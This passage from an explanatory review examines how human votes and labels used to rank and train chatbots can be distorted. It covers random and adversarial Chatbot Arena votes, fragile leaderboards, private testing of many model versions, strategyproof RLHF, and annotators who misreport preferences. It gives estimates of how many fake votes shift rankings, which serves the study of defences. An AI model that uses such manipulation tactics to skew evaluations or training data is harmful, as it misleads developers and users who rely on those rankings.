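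To estimate the damage from the first two kinds, the researchers took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models and treated them as the truth. They replaced some of these with random or adversarial votes, recalculated the ranking, and tracked three mid-ranked models. With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. With 10% adversarial votes, each model the votes promoted rose at least four places. At 1%, adversarial votes moved models only two or three places, and one model fell despite the votes in its favour, so shifts that small may be mostly chance.

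Random votes and votes that always go to one model have different effects. If a tenth of votes are random, a model that would win 60% of its matches wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. Every model's win rate moves slightly towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models but doesn't favour any of them. If a model would win half its matches, but a tenth of the votes in them go to it automatically, it wins 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%. That adds 0.2 points to its Bradley-Terry score, a bias that more votes will not average out.

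The simulation probably overstates how easily bad votes move most models. The three test models together appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, and a model's rank is easier to move when it rests on few comparisons. Ten percent is also a lot of votes on the live site, which had collected two million by October 2024. Zhao and colleagues managed to submit automated votes there, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking. The site also checks for abnormal voters afterwards, so these votes may not have counted.

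The researchers could not estimate how many real votes are apathetic or how many are adversarial, because they found no studies of what motivates ordinary visitors.

### Why bad votes are hard to recognize

Zhao and colleagues tested whether bad votes on subjective questions can be found by checking which ones disagree with the rest. They recruited four computer science students who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. They assessed the thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

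The four students hardly agreed. The researchers report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, for each of the five qualities in four pairings of models. The values, apparently printed as percentages, run from −0.12 to 0.27, and 17 of the 20 are below 0.12. Agreement was low even when one model was much stronger than the other. With so few annotators, each value is uncertain, but there is no sign of a shared standard that a filter could use.

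Filtering out disagreement on such questions would therefore remove honest votes along with random ones. It could also miss adversarial voters, who would look no more unusual than anyone else. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of models instead of single votes, because people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. But estimating a voter's ranking takes many votes, and a sincere voter with unusual taste may still look suspicious.

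The researchers don't want to discard arbitrary votes. If people split evenly on two models' answers to open-ended questions, that is evidence that the models are about equally good at them. Such votes do harm only when they make up so much of the data that they hide differences on questions where one model is better.

### Rankings that a few votes can change

In later simulations, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that fewer votes, about a thousand, could alter the ranking in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena with no defences. The researchers also worked with the platform on protections that make an attack more expensive.

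Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes designed to favor one model could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and gains of two or three places took under 2,000 votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so similar gains on the main text ranking, which has more than five million votes, might take up to 100,000. Estimates vary this much partly because a model needs far fewer votes to pass close rivals. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test this on a live ranking.

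They trace the weakness to the way the Bradley-Terry formula combines votes, which resembles the Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Voters can sometimes help their favourite by misreporting how they rank the others. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that documented such strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses a variant that gives much less weight to the lower places.

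A ranking can also be fragile when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In each of those two votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

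This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the two votes knowing all the others. It is also weak evidence about the quality of the voters, because rankings that involve no voters can be just as fragile. When Huang and colleagues applied the same method to basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team came first. Both rankings had a near-tie at the top. MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. The researchers credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which makes near-ties less likely.

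Companies can also influence a ranking without any dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance shifted each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in.

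A distorted ranking is poor evidence that voters tried to steer it, because sincere votes also distort rankings when visitors favour long and heavily formatted answers.

### What one dishonest labeller can do

When developers train a chatbot on several people's labels, the method they use to combine the labels determines what a dishonest labeller can gain. Suppose two people rate an answer from 0 to 100 and the developer takes the mean. If their honest ratings are 60 and 20, the mean is 40. If the first person reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 60, the result she wanted. If the second person expects this and reports 0, the mean of the two dishonest ratings is 50.

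A median removes the incentive to exaggerate in this simple case. If a third person rates the answer 30, the median of 60, 30 and 20 is 30, and it stays at 30 even if the first person reports 100. She could change it only by reporting less than 30, which would move the result further from the one she wants.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem for RLHF. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can expect a better result for herself by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof, one that aims for the highest average satisfaction and one that protects the least satisfied person. With the first method, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.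 Their proof uses a labeller who strongly disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

A labelling method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by manipulating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Average satisfaction can then be low, because the fixed voter might want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or the two options might both be bad.

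The researchers' own method combines cautious estimation with a median across labellers' estimated preferences. Under additional assumptions, it leaves labellers little to gain from misreporting and approaches the best result as the numbers of labellers and labels grow. It needs enough labels from each person to estimate their preferences separately, which many preference datasets don't have.

These results describe what could happen in the worst case. They don't show that labellers misreport, or that a labeller who did would know how to do much damage.

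### Exaggerating one choice at a time

An annotator cannot exaggerate her preference in a single pairwise choice. If she prefers answer A, she can either choose it or misreport her preference by choosing B. If she cares only about which of these two answers wins a majority vote, choosing B can only reduce A's chance of winning.

An annotator can have a reason to choose the answer she thinks is worse, because a reward model applies what it learns to other answers. Someone who dislikes jokes might reject a funny answer that she thinks is better, hoping to make the chatbot more serious. Over many pairs, such choices exaggerate her preference. Suppose two annotators each compare 100 plain answers with 100 joking ones. The first prefers the plain answer in 60 pairs and the second in 30, so plain answers win 45% of the labels if both label honestly. If the first annotator always chooses the plain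 answer, plain answers win 65%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their score goes from 0.2 points below that of the joking answers to 0.6 points above.

To do this, the first annotator must give 40 false labels, whereas one false number was enough in the rating example. Labellers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model also misreport by answering every comparison as if they had different preferences.

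Some labelling tasks ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, which makes exaggeration easier. An NVIDIA annotator could mark an answer as "much better" when she thinks it is only slightly better. NVIDIA limits the effect by averaging the three labels closest to each other, but this helps only when more than three people judge the item. Developers who discard strength ratings avoid the problem.

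### Who has a reason to steer

People have a reason to steer the outcome if they have a stake in it, believe they know how their feedback will be used, and have enough influence to make a false answer worthwhile. The people in these studies differ on all three.

| Person | Stake | Belief about use | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music listener | The songs they will hear | Often formed from experience | Large, because the feed is their own |
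| Ordinary Arena visitor | Little | Votes produce a ranking | One vote among millions |
| Arena voter with a job or a bet that depends on the ranking | Money | Votes produce a ranking | Small, unless they cast many votes or the race is close |
| Paid crowd worker | Usually little | Labels train or test a chatbot, but the details are unclear | Small in large projects, larger in small ones |

Paid workers usually have little stake in the outcome. They normally earn the same whichever answer they choose, and they may never use the chatbot they help to train. Cen and colleagues' participants, by contrast, expected their recommendations within minutes. A worker could still care about the result for political or moral reasons. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labellers who misreport to promote narratives that favour their own views, but offer no evidence that this happens.

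Workers often know that an AI will learn from their labels, since instructions such as Anthropic's mention it. They are much less likely to know which model will use the labels, how the developer will combine them with other people's, or what the model will learn from any one choice. Without that knowledge, a worker who wanted to steer the model would struggle to tell which false label would help.

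An annotator's influence depends on the number of people labelling. Thousands of people labelled HelpSteer3-Preference, so a typical annotator supplied a tiny fraction of the labels. In the study of research reports, which had 16 annotators, an equal share would be about 6%. Even in a larger project, an annotator who produces far more labels than others could have real influence.

Workers have a more immediate interest in passing quality checks and getting more work than in steering the outcome. Developers such as OpenAI and NVIDIA select annotators partly by how well their labels agree with other people's, so a worker who consistently tried to steer the outcome would risk looking bad at the job.

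The same checks give her a different reason to misreport her preference. Suppose she prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 70% of her colleagues to choose the longer one. She will then expect to match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time if she reports her own preference and 70% of the time if she chooses the longer answer. The false label helps her keep the job, even if she doesn't care what the chatbot learns from it.

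No one seems to have published a measurement of how often annotators choose the response they expect others to prefer. If this is common, it hides real differences in taste. For example, if the minority of Community Alignment's annotators who preferred prose had chosen lists to fit in, agreement would have risen and the developer would have lost the evidence that some people want prose. Checking annotators on clear-cut items, or on whether they repeat their own choices, would give them less reason to guess what everyone else prefers.
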